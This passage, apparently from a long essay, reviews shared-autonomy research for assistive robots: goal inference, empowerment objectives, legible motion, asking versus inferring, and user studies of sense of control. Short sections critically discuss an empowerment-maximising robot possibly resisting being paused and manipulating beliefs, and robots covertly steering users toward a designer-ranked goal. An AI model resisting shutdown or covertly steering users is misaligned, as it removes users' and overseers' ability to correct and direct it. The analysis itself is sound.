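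### Choosing the lowest expected cost

Javdani and colleagues' own method, hindsight optimisation, doesn't pick one goal. For each motion the robot could make, it works out how costly that motion would be under each goal, for example in time. It then averages these costs, weighting each by the probability of the goal, and chooses the motion with the lowest average:

expected cost of a motion = sum over goals of (probability of the goal × cost of the motion for that goal)

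Suppose moving forward carries a penalty of 4 whether Ruth wants the cup or the kettle, while moving left carries a penalty of 3 if she wants the cup and 6 if she wants the kettle. If p is the probability that she wants the cup, the expected penalty for moving left is 3p + 6(1 − p), or 6 − 3p. This is lower than the penalty for moving forward only when p is above two-thirds. At 60%, moving left has an expected penalty of 4.2, so the arm moves forward, whereas a system that considered only the most likely goal would move left.

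The robot can therefore help before it knows what the person wants. Javdani and colleagues' feeding robot could turn the fork the right way and bring it close to the plate before it was clear which bite the user wanted. The method can also make the robot more cautious about some mistakes than others. If moving left would carry the arm over the hot pan when Ruth wanted the kettle, a designer could raise the penalty for that mistake from 6 to 30. The arm would then go left only if the probability that she wanted the cup was above about 96%.

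The name comes from a shortcut. A perfect plan would account for everything the robot might learn later, which is too much to compute, so Javdani and colleagues calculate as if the robot will know the goal for certain at the next moment. A robot that makes this assumption never has a reason to ask a question or move in a way that would reveal the user's goal. They think this is acceptable because the user supplies inputs constantly anyway. That is reasonable for someone with a joystick, but less so for someone who controls the robot with one puff of air every few seconds.

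Ruth can correct this robot in two ways at once, since her input moves the arm directly and changes the probabilities. But the robot's average includes only the goals on its list. Javdani and colleagues wrote the cost formula by hand, and it measures distance to the target without counting obstacles, so the arm would take the short way over the pan unless someone added the pan to the formula. If Ruth does nothing, the arm still moves to whatever position is best on average, so she can't stop it by letting go of the joystick.

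### Widening what the person can do

A robot could avoid bad guesses by not guessing. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, propose that it should increase the person's empowerment, which measures how much the person's actions can affect what happens next. Formally, it is the largest possible mutual information between a sequence of the person's actions and the state of the world afterwards:

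empowerment = maximum of [H(outcome) − H(outcome, given the actions)]

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is large when many outcomes could happen. The second is large when the outcome remains uncertain after we know what the person did, for example because a door jams at random. The maximum is over all the ways the person might choose their actions. If every action has a certain result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different outcomes the person can bring about. If Ruth's wheelchair can reach two rooms, her empowerment is 1 bit (log₂ 2). If a robot opens the doors to two more rooms, her empowerment rises to 2 bits (log₂ 4). Opening a door too narrow for her chair does not increase it, and neither does opening a second door to the same room.

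Du and colleagues compared this approach with goal inference in a simulation where an assistant could move four heavy blocks that trapped a simplified computer "person" in the middle of a grid. When the assistant considered only two goals and one was correct, goal inference always worked, and the person took 2.57 steps on average. When the true goal was missing from the list, success fell to 55%. In the failures, the assistant put a block on top of the true goal. The person then stood beside it and waited, which gave the assistant no evidence of its mistake. Assistance by empowerment succeeded every time, though it took 4.8 steps. It therefore works when the goal is unlisted, as Ruth's balcony was, but it is slower than goal inference that guesses correctly.

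Du and colleagues also tested the method with 20 people playing a spacecraft-landing computer game. Players landed successfully 33% of the time with a software copilot trained partly on a rough measure of empowerment, compared with 17% with a copilot trained without it. The improvement seems to have come from keeping the craft steady. Players also rated their control higher with the empowerment-trained copilot, at 4.7 out of 7 against 3.6, but this difference was not significant after correction for the number of questions. Giving empowerment too much weight made the copilot override the player and hover.

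### What empowerment leaves out

Empowerment does not depend on what the person values, so a door to a broom cupboard adds as much to it as a door to the garden. Using an option adds nothing in itself, and most goals use up options. When Ruth cracks an egg into a pan, she can no longer boil it. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers et al., 2024) gives the more serious example of a couple who can take fewer kinds of holiday once they have a child, but an assistant should not try to stop people having children.

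Myers and colleagues use a variant, effective empowerment, which measures how much the person's actions affect the future given how they actually behave. This keeps the robot from opening doors that nobody uses. But an action Ruth never takes adds nothing to the score, so the robot would have no reason to clear the way to a balcony she had given up trying to reach.

They prove that effective empowerment guarantees a minimum for how well the person does on average, if the person's possible goals are spread evenly over all states of the world and every state stays reachable. Neither condition holds in a kitchen, because Ruth wants the cup in her hand much more often than on the floor, and a broken egg stays broken. Their tests used only simulated people. In a cramped kitchen from the cooking game Overcooked, their assistant scored 91 points, against 39 for one that inferred what the person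 wanted. But an assistant that moved at random scored 69, so this particular method of inference was a weak baseline.

More options can also burden the user. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes a measure of how reliably a person can attain goals, allowing for the mistakes people make. An assistant that maximised plain empowerment would offer the longest possible menu, but one that maximised this measure would stop adding items once the extra choice made the person more likely to choose badly. For someone who scans a menu with one switch, that point might come after about five items.

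The robot's objective can also leave out other people. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, simulated a grid with a user, a bystander and an assistant that moved boxes to increase the user's empowerment. They counted the bystander as disempowered if they had less influence over the future than with a reference assistant, such as one that moved at random. This happened in 27% to 96% of the generated layouts, depending on the set-up. The grid results are little evidence of how often this would happen in a flat, but a robot there could clear Ruth's path by stacking boxes in front of the cupboard where her aide keeps the gloves.

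A robot that aims to empower its user may sometimes be hard to correct. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) lists possible side effects of a refined version of this aim, including manipulating people's beliefs and sometimes refusing to let people pause the system. A machine that increases someone's power has, by its own measure, a reason to keep running. Nobody has shown a wheelchair refusing to be paused, but a designer could rule this out by making the stop button independent of the robot's calculations.

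Empowerment therefore seems best as a fallback when no goal on the list fits. Du and colleagues suggest such a hybrid, and note that their simulated failures would have ended if the assistant had switched to empowerment and moved the block off the goal. Even then, the designer has to decide which outcomes count as different.

### Making the guess visible

Whichever method the robot uses, Ruth can correct a wrong guess only if she knows about it. In 2026, two teams tested ways to show users what the robot has inferred.

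*Legible Shared Autonomy* uses the arm's own motion as the signal. For each possible motion, the robot calculates how probable it would be if a person were steering towards the inferred goal, and divides that by how probable it would be if they were steering towards the most similar alternative. It then picks a motion that makes progress and has a high ratio. Suppose the kettle is 10 degrees to the right of the cup, as seen from the hand. Under the user model from the hallway example, with β = 2, a straight motion to the cup is only 1.03 times as probable for the cup as for the kettle. If the arm first swings 30 degrees to the left of the cup, the motion takes longer, but the ratio rises to 1.22 and the kettle looks less likely.

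In the first experiment, 20 people used a game controller to steer a dot towards one of two targets that lay in almost the same direction. The program paused halfway for them to report whether the robot had understood their intention and which target it had inferred.

| Halfway through the movement | Ordinary help | Medium legibility | High legibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The robot understood me" | 38% | 96% | 99% |
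| Named the inferred target correctly | 54% | 96% | 99% |
| Rating of collaboration (out of 10) | 4.25 | 7.00 | 6.95 |

With ordinary help, people named the target correctly only slightly more than half the time. The strongest setting made the guess slightly clearer but did not improve the collaboration rating, and some participants found it too assertive. In the second experiment, 15 people used a real robotic arm to reach for one of two boxes 8 cm apart. Legible motion reduced the effort they put into the controls by 27% but lengthened the movement by 12%, from 9.9 to 11.1 seconds. Many people who tire easily would probably accept an extra second in exchange for less effort.

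The experiments don't show what happens when the robot is confident in a wrong guess, which is when visibility matters most. A mistake should be easier to spot when the robot's motion is clear. But the robot also takes more control as its confidence rises, up to a share of 0.8, so the user might see the mistake sooner and find it harder to undo. When the user releases the stick, the robot takes over completely. That is convenient if the guess is right, but Ruth might let go because of a spasm, or because she wants the arm to stop.

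In *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026) used a screen and a voice instead. Twenty-five people from a university campus used a robotic arm to put groceries on shelves and to sort rubbish from a cluttered table into recycling bins. Each person did both tasks in six ways: with no help, with blended help but no feedback, and with the same help plus one of four kinds of feedback. The screen showed either a box around the robot's best guess or boxes around every candidate, with confidence scores. The voice either named the best guess when it changed or read out the leading candidates with percentages.

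With all four kinds of feedback, the robot's inferred goal matched the person's more of the time and changed less often. None was significantly better than the others on these measures. The inference method was the same throughout, so the improvement must have come from people adjusting their steering when they saw or heard a wrong guess. This is good evidence that revealing the robot's guesses makes them easier to correct, though it also means that people were learning to steer in a way the robot could interpret.

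Showing more of the robot's belief did not consistently help. On the simpler shelving task, 52% preferred the screen with all the scores and 24% the single box. On the cluttered table, 48% preferred the single box and 16% the scores. Only the single box significantly raised trust compared with no feedback, and only in the sorting task. Nobody preferred the longer spoken version in one task, and 8% did in the other. It makes sense to start with a single highlighted guess and let the user turn on more detail. The study did not include people with motor impairments, and a tablet is less useful to someone who can't easily turn their head from the spoon to the screen. A short spoken word might work better for that person, even though most of the students preferred visual feedback.

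### Asking instead of inferring

A robot could also ask Ruth what she wants. Whether that is worth her effort depends on how uncertain the robot is and how bad a mistake would be. In the earlier example, if the cup and the kettle are equally likely, the arm's best move is forward, at a cost of 4. If Ruth told it her goal first, it would go left at a cost of 3 half the time and forward at a cost of 4 otherwise, for an average of 3.5. Her answer saves 0.5 on average, so the robot should ask only if the question costs her less than that. When the cup is 90% likely, her answer saves only 0.2.

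Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues (2024), in *To Ask or Not To Ask*, tried to measure the workload of answering a robot's questions. In an online study, 14 people with mobility limitations, three occupational therapists who imitated such limitations and 89 people without limitations answered questions from a simulated feeding robot, often while doing something else. The questions asked them to choose a food's name from a list, draw a box around the food, or explain why the robot had failed to pick it up. The average workload score was 0.40 for the disabled participants and therapists and 0.36 for the others, a small but statistically significant difference.

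The team then built a robot that asks how to pick up a piece of food only when its uncertainty outweighs the predicted workload for the user. In a test with 19 people, one of whom had multiple sclerosis, it succeeded 26% more than a robot that never asked and increased workload 47% less than one that always asked. The questions were about the robot's technique, so the results are better evidence of the burden of answering than of the value of asking people about their goals. Still, they suggest that a few well-timed questions can be worth the interruption.

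More troublingly, the robot in the team's simulations was worse at picking up food when it predicted workload from the answers of disabled participants and therapists than when it used those of people without limitations. It asked for help less often, and its average score fell from 0.67 to 0.34. A robot that always asked scored 0.73. Disabled users would therefore face fewer questions but lose about half their successful bites. Some would accept this, but a hungry person might prefer to answer. The right balance between questions and food depends on the user's priorities, so the user ought to be able to set it.

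People who make more input errors face the opposite problem. In a simple model in *Model-Based Soft Maximization*, a robot helping a patient person with a 10% error rate asks for confirmation twice before obeying a command, and it asks more times if the person's choices are less reliable. Ruth would then have to puff three times instead of once, and she could make an error in either confirmation. It would be better for the robot to ask only before actions that are hard to reverse, such as tipping the pan, and otherwise to start slowly and let her interrupt.

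Neither inferring nor asking is always better for privacy. Inference may require a camera in Ruth's kitchen and a record of her habits, including when she goes to the bathroom. Asking requires less stored information. But if the wheelchair asks aloud, in front of her dinner guests, whether she wants the bathroom, it reveals something to them that a silent guess would not. Asking through a private screen or an earpiece would avoid this.

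The effect of questions on Ruth's dignity is harder to weigh. Asking her what she wants for supper treats the decision as hers, which Ken failed to do when he answered for his partner. But nobody asks non-disabled people to confirm that they meant to pick up a cup, and after twenty such questions in a day, Ruth might reasonably feel that the robot was supervising her. It seems right for the robot to ask about matters she would want to decide and infer the rest, provided she can overrule its guesses. An engineer can't know in advance which matters she would want to decide.

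### Steering people to a different goal

All these methods assume that the robot should help with whatever goal the user has. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) drops that assumption. Its robot may have information the user lacks, for example that a bottle is too heavy or a grasp is unstable. The robot therefore uses the user's inputs to estimate both their goal and their "adaptability", the probability that they will switch to the robot's goal when they see the robot move towards it. A user whose adaptability is 0.5 at each step has a 12.5% chance of still holding to their own goal after three steps, compared with 73% if it is 0.1.

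The robot receives a reward for reaching either goal, larger for the better one, and a penalty for each step on which it seems to disagree with the user. Suppose the better bottle is worth 4 points more than the user's choice and the robot loses 1 point for each second of disagreement. If the user would give way after two seconds, the robot would lose only 2 points, so it keeps going towards its own choice. It complies if the user would hold out for ten seconds, because it would then lose 10 points.

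In an experiment with 51 people who used an assistive arm to clear a table, the human-robot team performed better with this robot than with one that always followed the user's preference, and people's trust in the robot remained high. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) also reports that a robot that never adapted to the user performed best but lost users' trust. Performance means reaching the goal that the researchers had ranked higher. That may be a fair measure for clearing a table, because few people care which bottle goes first, but it would be a bad one if the bottles held red and white wine and the user wanted a particular one.

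The reward formula also weighs the user's wish against other things, which is the mistake Groll's surgeon made with Bob. In the invented example, if the whole movement took only three seconds, the robot would lose just 3 points even if the person never gave way, and the arm would go to the other bottle. An engineer could raise the penalty until this never happened, but the user's authority would still depend on a number someone else had chosen.

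Adaptability is especially hard to estimate in disabled people. Ruth might stop pushing because she agrees with the robot, because her hand is tired, or because she has learned that pushing doesn't work. If the robot treats all three as willingness to switch, it will most strongly steer the people least able to resist.

Steering informs the user when it gives them a reason they can assess. If the arm pauses and a screen shows that the left bottle is likely to slip, Ruth learns something about how to reach her own goal. She can choose the one on the right, or insist on the left one because it holds the vinegar. Even a silent movement can inform her if she can tell where the arm is going and has reason to think it has detected a problem. This steering is acceptable because she can keep her goal with no more effort than it took to choose it.

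Steering manipulates users when it works by bypassing their judgement. Suppose a relative has ranked decaffeinated coffee above ordinary coffee, and each morning the arm drifts towards the decaffeinated jar, a little more strongly when Ruth's pushes are weak. She may drink the decaffeinated coffee, and even trust the robot, without having found a reason to change her mind. We can't use high trust ratings to distinguish this case from the slipping bottle, because people can trust a machine that is steering them without their knowledge. A better test would be to explain the steering to users and see how many still choose the robot's goal.

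## How much control users want

People can feel in control of a robot even while it steers them without their knowledge. This is a problem because most evidence about how much control people want comes from asking how much they felt they had. Their actual control depends on whether the robot would have acted differently if they had wanted it to.

Studies since 2010 mostly suggest that users don't necessarily prefer more help when it makes them faster or more successful, though few of these studies involved many disabled people. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) point out in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* that many designers assume users will prefer it.

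### An early trial with disabled users

Engineers at the University of Central Florida added cameras and touch sensors to the Manus, a commercial robotic arm. Ten people who had lived with spinal cord injuries for an average of nearly 17 years used it for one to two hours a week over three weeks. They used the arm to fetch six everyday items from two shelves, one at counter height and one near the floor. Most of them couldn't pick up any of the items unaided.

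The researchers randomly divided the participants into two groups. People in the manual group controlled the position and tilt of the gripper themselves. People in the automatic group clicked on an object in a camera image, and the arm moved to it and grasped it.

Kim, Hazlett and colleagues reported the first results in 2010, in *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction*. The automatic group was faster and needed fewer commands, but it was no more satisfied. On a scale from −3 to +3 for the arm's effect on competence, adaptability and self-esteem, the automatic group averaged 2.00 and the manual group 2.19. The difference is small relative to the automatic group's standard deviation of 0.67, and the automatic group scored higher on self-esteem. Each person tried only one mode, so nobody could compare them. The trial therefore doesn't show that people prefer manual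 control, but it is some evidence that making a robot faster doesn't necessarily make its users more satisfied. Both averages were high, perhaps because having an arm at all mattered more to these people than how it worked.

According to *How Autonomy Impacts Performance And Satisfaction* (Kim, Knudsen et al., 2012), the manual group improved with practice and was about as fast as the automatic group by the end of the three weeks. The automatic mode still took much less effort. In exit interviews, participants said they could benefit from the arm's autonomy but liked being in charge when they operated it manually.

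Satisfaction fell as people needed more commands in the automatic group (a correlation of −0.90), but the correlation was only −0.30 in the manual group. Kim and colleagues infer that people tolerate their own poor performance better than a machine's. Correlations in such small groups are unreliable, but a later experiment with a feeding robot found something similar.

### Faster help that felt like less control

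Javdani and colleagues ran two experiments with their hindsight method, which starts helping before the robot has identified the user's goal. In the first, ten people with experience in robotics used joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. They did this once with the hindsight method and once with ordinary blending, which gave no help until the robot's hand was near an object.

The ten participants were faster with the hindsight method and noticed this. They also used the joystick less, but felt significantly less in control. Their average preference was 2.9 on a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (hindsight). One explained, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own." With so few people, the preference for blending could be chance.

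Some participants who preferred the hindsight method let the robot do most of the task and pushed only to show which object they wanted. Those who preferred blending often pushed against the robot's help. Javdani and colleagues calculated how the robot would have helped one of these users if it had known the right object from the start, and the user's pushes would sometimes have opposed that help too. This person evidently wanted a different route to the object, as did the users who had told SAPS their goal and still complained that it resisted them.

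The second experiment used a harder task. Twenty-three non-disabled people (22 in the analysis) tried to spear one of three bites of food with a fork held by a Kinova arm, using a two-axis joystick that required switching between three modes. Each person tried four methods: steering without help, blending, the hindsight method and full autonomy. Each step up in robot autonomy reduced both joystick movement and the feeling of control.

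This time, though, people liked the hindsight method significantly more than blending. The hardest part was turning the fork to face downwards at the start, when blending had not yet identified the bite. One participant said of blending that "most of the hard work was done by me." People seem willing to feel less in control in exchange for help with something difficult, but not for help with something they could easily have done themselves.

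Full autonomy was the fastest method. On average, participants ranked it below steering without help, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. One complained that "it did not account for the marshmallow I wanted", and another said it "made me feel inadequate." Participants chose which bite to go for with the other three methods, but in full autonomy the robot chose, so it would often have gone for the wrong one. Full autonomy therefore took away both the steering and the choice of food. The experiment didn't include a robot that let the person choose a bite and then did everything else, as Central Florida's automatic mode did with objects on a shelf. The complaints are good evidence that people dislike a robot choosing their food, but much weaker evidence that they dislike a robot doing all the moving.

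Collier and colleagues come closer to separating the two. Their 24 participants used a joystick to guide a robot arm to an object, while the researchers varied the robot's share of control from none to all. As that share rose, the arm took a shorter path, but participants' sense of agency, or feeling of control, fell even though the robot knew the target from the start. Even when the robot chose the direction entirely, the arm moved only while the participant pushed the joystick, at the speed the participant set.

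The usual explanation is that people compare what they expect an action to do with what happens. If Ruth pushes the joystick left and her robot arm moves forward and left, the mismatch makes the movement feel less like hers, even if it takes her to the cup by a better route. Collier and colleagues cite other studies in which automation increased people's sense of agency, so losing it isn't inevitable. The loss may also matter less to someone who finds every push tiring. Neither team set out to recruit disabled people, and a person who can hold a joystick comfortably may enjoy steering in a way Ruth does not.

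### What disabled diners said

In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues (2020) studied ten people with mobility impairments, most with spinal cord injuries, who can't easily feed themselves. The participants ate fruit from a fork on a robotic arm in a laboratory. In the low-autonomy mode, they chose the fruit, the angle at which the fork pierced it, the angle at which the fork approached their mouth, and when it approached. In each of three other modes, the robot took over one of the last three decisions.

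They showed no clear preference between these modes. They agreed that the low-autonomy mode took more effort than full autonomy, which they had tried earlier, but they would still have used the low-autonomy mode. Eight more disabled people who watched videos of the modes had no clear preference either.

The experiment favored the user's decisions, because the researchers had tuned the robot so that any angle a participant chose would work and had deliberately added mistakes to some of the automated trials. But even the low-autonomy robot did all the moving. One participant, who had used a similar arm with no automation, estimated that picking up and eating a piece of fruit with that arm would take about 45 minutes. The trials averaged a minute and a half. The results therefore apply to a few small decisions within a largely automated meal, and aren't evidence that anyone would rather control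 the fork's movement themselves.

Participants also wanted different things. One man with an injury at the very top of the spine wanted to give a single command, after which "I want the robot to decide everything else", but he added that "what I do want to control is the speed." Another thought autonomy was better for most things, but wanted the robot to ask him how to proceed if it failed. The six people with the most severe impairments gave the robot higher ratings for control, effort and daily use than the other four did. They rated the robot higher in general, so these ratings don't necessarily show that they wanted more automation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that people who can move more expect more from a robot.

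Participants preferred to give the robot commands by voice when they ate alone. When they ate with a caregiver, they rated a screen more highly on most questions, though they disagreed about whether the screen or the voice system was more disruptive. One man said the voice system kept interrupting the conversation, while another liked being able to say what he wanted and carry on talking.

### Living with the robot

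Trials in people's homes are rarer and much smaller. *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (Park, Hoshi and colleagues, 2019) describes an early one. It used a large two-armed robot that scooped food, wiped the spoon or brought it to the user's mouth when the user clicked a button. Eight people with motor impairments tried the robot in a laboratory, and Henry Evans, who has quadriplegia and cannot speak, fed himself with it at home. Participants generally found it comfortable, safe and easy to use. But they had no version with more or less autonomy to compare it with, and Evans had helped develop it.

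A later feeding robot, described in *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, lets the user switch between levels of autonomy during a meal. Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues designed it with two men who have quadriplegia. One of these men and five other disabled people each used it to eat a meal on a university campus. Most felt more in control than when a caregiver fed them, for example because they could get the next bite when they wanted it. They felt this even though the robot typically took between one minute and nearly two and a half minutes per bite, compared with 18 to 30 seconds for people without disabilities.

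How much control people feel they have depends on what they compare the robot with. A feeding robot may seem to take control away from someone who usually feeds themselves, but give it back to someone who is usually fed by others. This is a good reason not to rely on non-disabled participants, even when the robot and the task are realistic.

The co-designer who had eaten on campus then used the robot at home for ten meals over five days. He could let it carry on by itself, pause it and choose what it should do next, or steer it directly. In six of the meals, the robot brought at least 80% of the bites to his mouth without any steering from him. In the other four, he combined automation with steering. When bad lighting interfered with face detection, he steered the fork himself because he didn't want it "nearing my eyes." But when the researchers discussed letting him edit the robot's model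 of the obstacles around him, he said, "Totally automate that. Just the thought of it makes my head hurt."

He managed to eat while watching television and while a caregiver did the laundry, but not while working, because the robot needed his attention and he couldn't dictate text while chewing. He enjoyed the robot more at dinner than at breakfast, when he felt he should be working. He also expected his caregivers to offer to feed him if the robot took too long to set up, and he thought this would be reasonable. More control can therefore require both the user's attention and someone else's time, and whether it is worthwhile may vary from meal to meal.

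Yang, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) tested more direct control in *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia*. A man with no movement or feeling below his injury used a wheeled robot at home for twelve days. Electrodes in a sleeve on each forearm detected the faint muscle signals that remained when he attempted a gesture, and each gesture moved the robot in a particular way. He did eleven tasks, including drinking, opening doors and positioning a tablet to photograph an aquarium. The robot could also line itself up with an object he named aloud, and help him drive between rooms and avoid collisions.

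Yang and colleagues report that this help was particularly useful for tasks that involved a lot of driving. This is some evidence that people can keep the interesting decisions and hand over the tedious ones, though it comes from one person. His direct control also depended on the researchers, who typically retrained his gesture-recognition software twice a day.

### Other people's control and the risk of the task

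If Ruth hands over control, it may go to a manufacturer's program or another person. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) asked 21 people aged 18 to 34 to imagine using four household robots and answer six questions about their sense of agency with each. The researchers then fitted a statistical model to the answers.

| Imagined robot | Predicted sense of agency (out of 5) |
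|---|---|
| The user steers it by remote control | 3.4 |
| It acts by itself in the way the user has taught it | 2.5 |
| It acts by itself as the manufacturer programmed it | 1.5 |
| A hired operator steers it by remote control | 1.4, or 2.6 if the user trusts the operator |

People's sense of control is 0.9 points lower with a robot that acts by itself as they have taught it than with one they steer, and 2.0 points lower with one that a hired operator steers. Their sense of control seems to depend less on whether the robot moves by itself than on whose instructions it follows, which fits the idea that users mind other people's goals more than they mind automation. The comparison is slightly imperfect because the manufacturer's robot was described as one that might start chores without being told to, which would make most people feel less in control whoever had programmed it.

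Participants' preferences also depended on the risk. For watering plants or fetching the mail, they mostly preferred the robots that act by themselves. For preparing a snack for a child with allergies, or fetching their own medicine after surgery, they overwhelmingly wanted to steer the robot themselves and ranked the manufacturer's robot last.

Steering the robot in a risky situation isn't always safer, though wanting to is understandable. Some participants worried about how well they could control the robot, and Ruth would have even more reason to worry if she had to move a hot pan by switching between four modes. She might want to choose the pan and keep a stop button within reach, but let the robot choose the path. The survey didn't offer that option, and nobody in it used a robot. It also didn't focus on disabled people. Many of them already have aides in their homes, so they might find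 a remote operator less strange than a group of students would, or more intrusive.

### Feeling in control without giving commands

In *Control Without Control*, Gupta, Puthuveetil and colleagues (2026) suggest that people can feel in control even when a robot acts by itself, if it responds to their natural behaviour. They call this implicit control. To support the idea, they analysed comments from people who had tried two feeding systems.

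The first system, WAFFLE, uses glasses that detect head movements and the vibrations of chewing and speech. It holds back an Obi feeding robot while the person is chewing or talking and lets the robot continue when they seem ready. Fifteen non-disabled people and two people with motor impairments compared WAFFLE with a robot that waited for them to open their mouth and one that delivered bites at fixed intervals. The second system, CRAFTT, uses a camera to look for signs of discomfort in the person's face, head movements and gaze. It then adjusts how fast the spoon approaches and how far away it stops. Twenty-six non-disabled people compared CRAFTT with a robot that didn't adapt.

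In 11 of 15 relevant comments about WAFFLE and 13 of 15 about CRAFTT, participants said they felt in control because the robot seemed to respond to them. One disabled participant said, "I'm in control of the meal", because WAFFLE stopped when they wanted it to. Some people who tried CRAFTT liked it but couldn't say what it was responding to.

A few people preferred opening their mouth, which gave them a clear way to call for a bite. One said delaying the robot with WAFFLE meant "coming up with something" to do. WAFFLE sometimes failed to detect chewing, so people had to watch it, and some felt they had to keep unnaturally still.

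The appeal for someone like Ruth is obvious, since each command she doesn't have to give saves her a puff or a push. But the evidence that it would work for her is weak. Only two of the 43 participants had motor impairments. For each system, one researcher sorted the comments, starting from themes the team expected to find, and some of the researchers had helped build the systems. Chewing and facial expressions may also be harder to interpret in someone who has had a stroke or has a muscle disease. CRAFTT might misclassify a facial spasm as discomfort and hold the spoon out of reach.

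Gupta and colleagues define the sense of control as the user's perception that their behaviour meaningfully influences the robot. But influence is less than control: a passenger's gasp may make a taxi driver brake, but it doesn't let the passenger choose the route. Gupta and colleagues accept that designers may want to combine implicit control with explicit commands, such as a safety override. Explicit commands of this kind seem essential for a robot that puts a fork in someone's mouth.

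### Fewer than forty disabled users

People may want to keep particular decisions, such as what to eat, when the next bite comes and how fast the fork approaches, while often being happy to hand over the rest. The man who wanted the robot to decide everything except the speed and the man who wanted his obstacle model automated both fit this pattern. It would also explain why people complained more about the missing marshmallow than about not steering. Argall's claim that users overwhelmingly prefer to give up as little control as possible therefore looks too simple, though the pattern comes from a few studies and none of them tested it directly.

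Fewer than 40 disabled people used a robot across all these trials. Most had spinal cord injuries, so the results may not apply to someone with cerebral palsy, whose movements are hard to control, or someone with ALS, whose abilities keep changing. *Cyber Human Interaction*, a review by Rupp and Behal (2022), still lists how much autonomy a robot should have as an unanswered question. Behal had worked on the Central Florida trial more than a decade earlier. The review also reports that older adults without specific disabilities were happy for robots to clean or look after the lawn but preferred a person's help with cooking, a difference that a single number for how much autonomy people want would hide.

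The trials were also short. People might rate a new robot too high because it is exciting, or too low because they don't yet know what it will do. One of Javdani and colleagues' participants disliked the hindsight method at first but slightly preferred it after learning how it behaved. Practice can also make manual control more attractive, as it seems to have done in Central Florida. The longest home trial lasted twelve days, which is too short to show what someone would choose after a year.

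Fatigue is probably the most important gap in these trials. None of them tracked how a person's preference changed as they grew tired, though many disabled people have to ration their effort across a day. Someone who enjoys steering the fork for the first ten bites might want the robot to take over for the next twenty, and a setting based on their average preference would suit neither half of the meal. It makes more sense to let people change the robot's level of autonomy as they go, provided this takes little effort.

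### When feeling and fact come apart

A sense of control is weak evidence that a robot is serving someone's goal, because people can have either without the other.

In Javdani and colleagues' feeding experiment, eight people failed to spear a bite when the robot was fully autonomous, and five of them commented on the algorithm's failure. When people shared control with the robot, they didn't blame it, even for failures it had caused by lining up the fork badly. Sharing control may make people accept the robot's mistakes as their own. A user who feels in control might therefore never report a fault that repeatedly makes them miss bites.

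People can also feel in control of a robot whose priorities they didn't choose. CRAFTT balances the person's comfort against efficiency and physical strain. Some participants felt that it understood them, but the designers had decided what to balance. An institution that cared mostly about finishing lunch quickly could give speed more weight, and the robot might still respond to winces often enough to seem considerate.

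Collier and colleagues propose that a robot could estimate the user's loss of control from the angle between the motion the user commands and the robot's actual motion. This angle would be a useful warning sign but a poor thing to minimise. Suppose Ruth's robot arm is 50 centimetres from a row of jars and moves 10 degrees to the left of where she is pushing. It will miss the jar she was aiming for by almost 9 centimetres, which could be enough to reach the decaffeinated coffee instead. She might not notice a deviation of 10 degrees, though she might notice one of 60 degrees immediately. Minimising the angle would therefore make the robot feel better to use without necessarily making it go where she wants.

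A robot can serve someone's goal without making them feel in control. In the grasping experiment, people felt clearly less in control with the hindsight method than with the other method, but they rated the two more similarly on whether the robot did what they wanted. Collier and colleagues' participants felt less in control when the robot took a more direct route to the correct object. If Ruth asks for soup in the blue bowl and then reads a book until it arrives, she may feel little control over the arm and not mind.

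For some people, feeling in control is part of what they want. The other co-designer of the feeding robot, who died before he could use it at home, had long let only his mother feed him. He looked forward to a robot because "it would be me feeding me". A robot that delivered every bite perfectly but left him feeling that something else was feeding him would have failed at one of his aims. Sense of control is worth measuring as evidence about that aim, but it doesn't show whether the robot meets a user's other aims.

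Javdani and colleagues had participants name the bite they wanted before steering, so the researchers could check whether they got it. A stricter test of users' control would ask some of them to switch to another bite halfway through, or to stop the fork near their mouth, and record how often the robot complied and how much effort it took. Full autonomy in that experiment would fail the switching test, since users had no say in the bite. For someone who uses sip-and-puff, the test should count puffs as well as seconds, because if redirecting the robot takes twelve puffs, the user may in practice be unable to do it.

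Under the test, control would count in a robot's favor even if people seldom used it. The man who ate ten meals at home often let the robot do the work. He said he would have been frustrated if it had kept repeating a mistake, but that with this robot, "it is within my control."

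## Letting users set how the machine moves

A person can tell a feeding robot to pause between bites, but a powered exoskeleton pushes with every stride, too often for the wearer to approve each push. The wearer's control over how it moves depends mostly on its settings, such as how hard the motors push and when. A computer often chooses these settings by searching for the ones that score best on a formula called an objective function. Whoever writes this formula decides what the settings are meant to achieve.

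### What the formula rewards

The usual objective for a walking exoskeleton is to minimise metabolic cost, the energy the wearer's body uses. Researchers estimate it from the oxygen the wearer breathes in and the carbon dioxide they breathe out. Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking* that most studies that tune an exoskeleton while someone walks in it use this objective. It is a reasonable choice because many people with weak legs tire quickly, and it suits someone who wants to walk further. But it may not suit someone who mainly wants to feel steady on a wet pavement.

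Even if the formula includes comfort, someone still has to decide how much comfort counts. One setting might cut energy use by 15% and score 4 for discomfort, while another cuts it by 10% and scores 1. If the formula subtracts one point for each point of discomfort, the first setting scores higher, 11 to 9. If it subtracts two, the second scores higher, 8 to 7. Measuring the wearer's breath more accurately wouldn't show which formula was right. Schäfer and colleagues similarly argue that even if researchers could measure every relevant factor, they would still not know how to weight them.

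Metabolic cost can also be the wrong measure for people who cannot move their legs. Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019), in *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, recorded it while people walked in the Atalante exoskeleton. The measurements did not show which walking patterns people liked, because the exoskeleton does the walking without needing effort from the wearer.

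### Do people prefer the settings that save energy?

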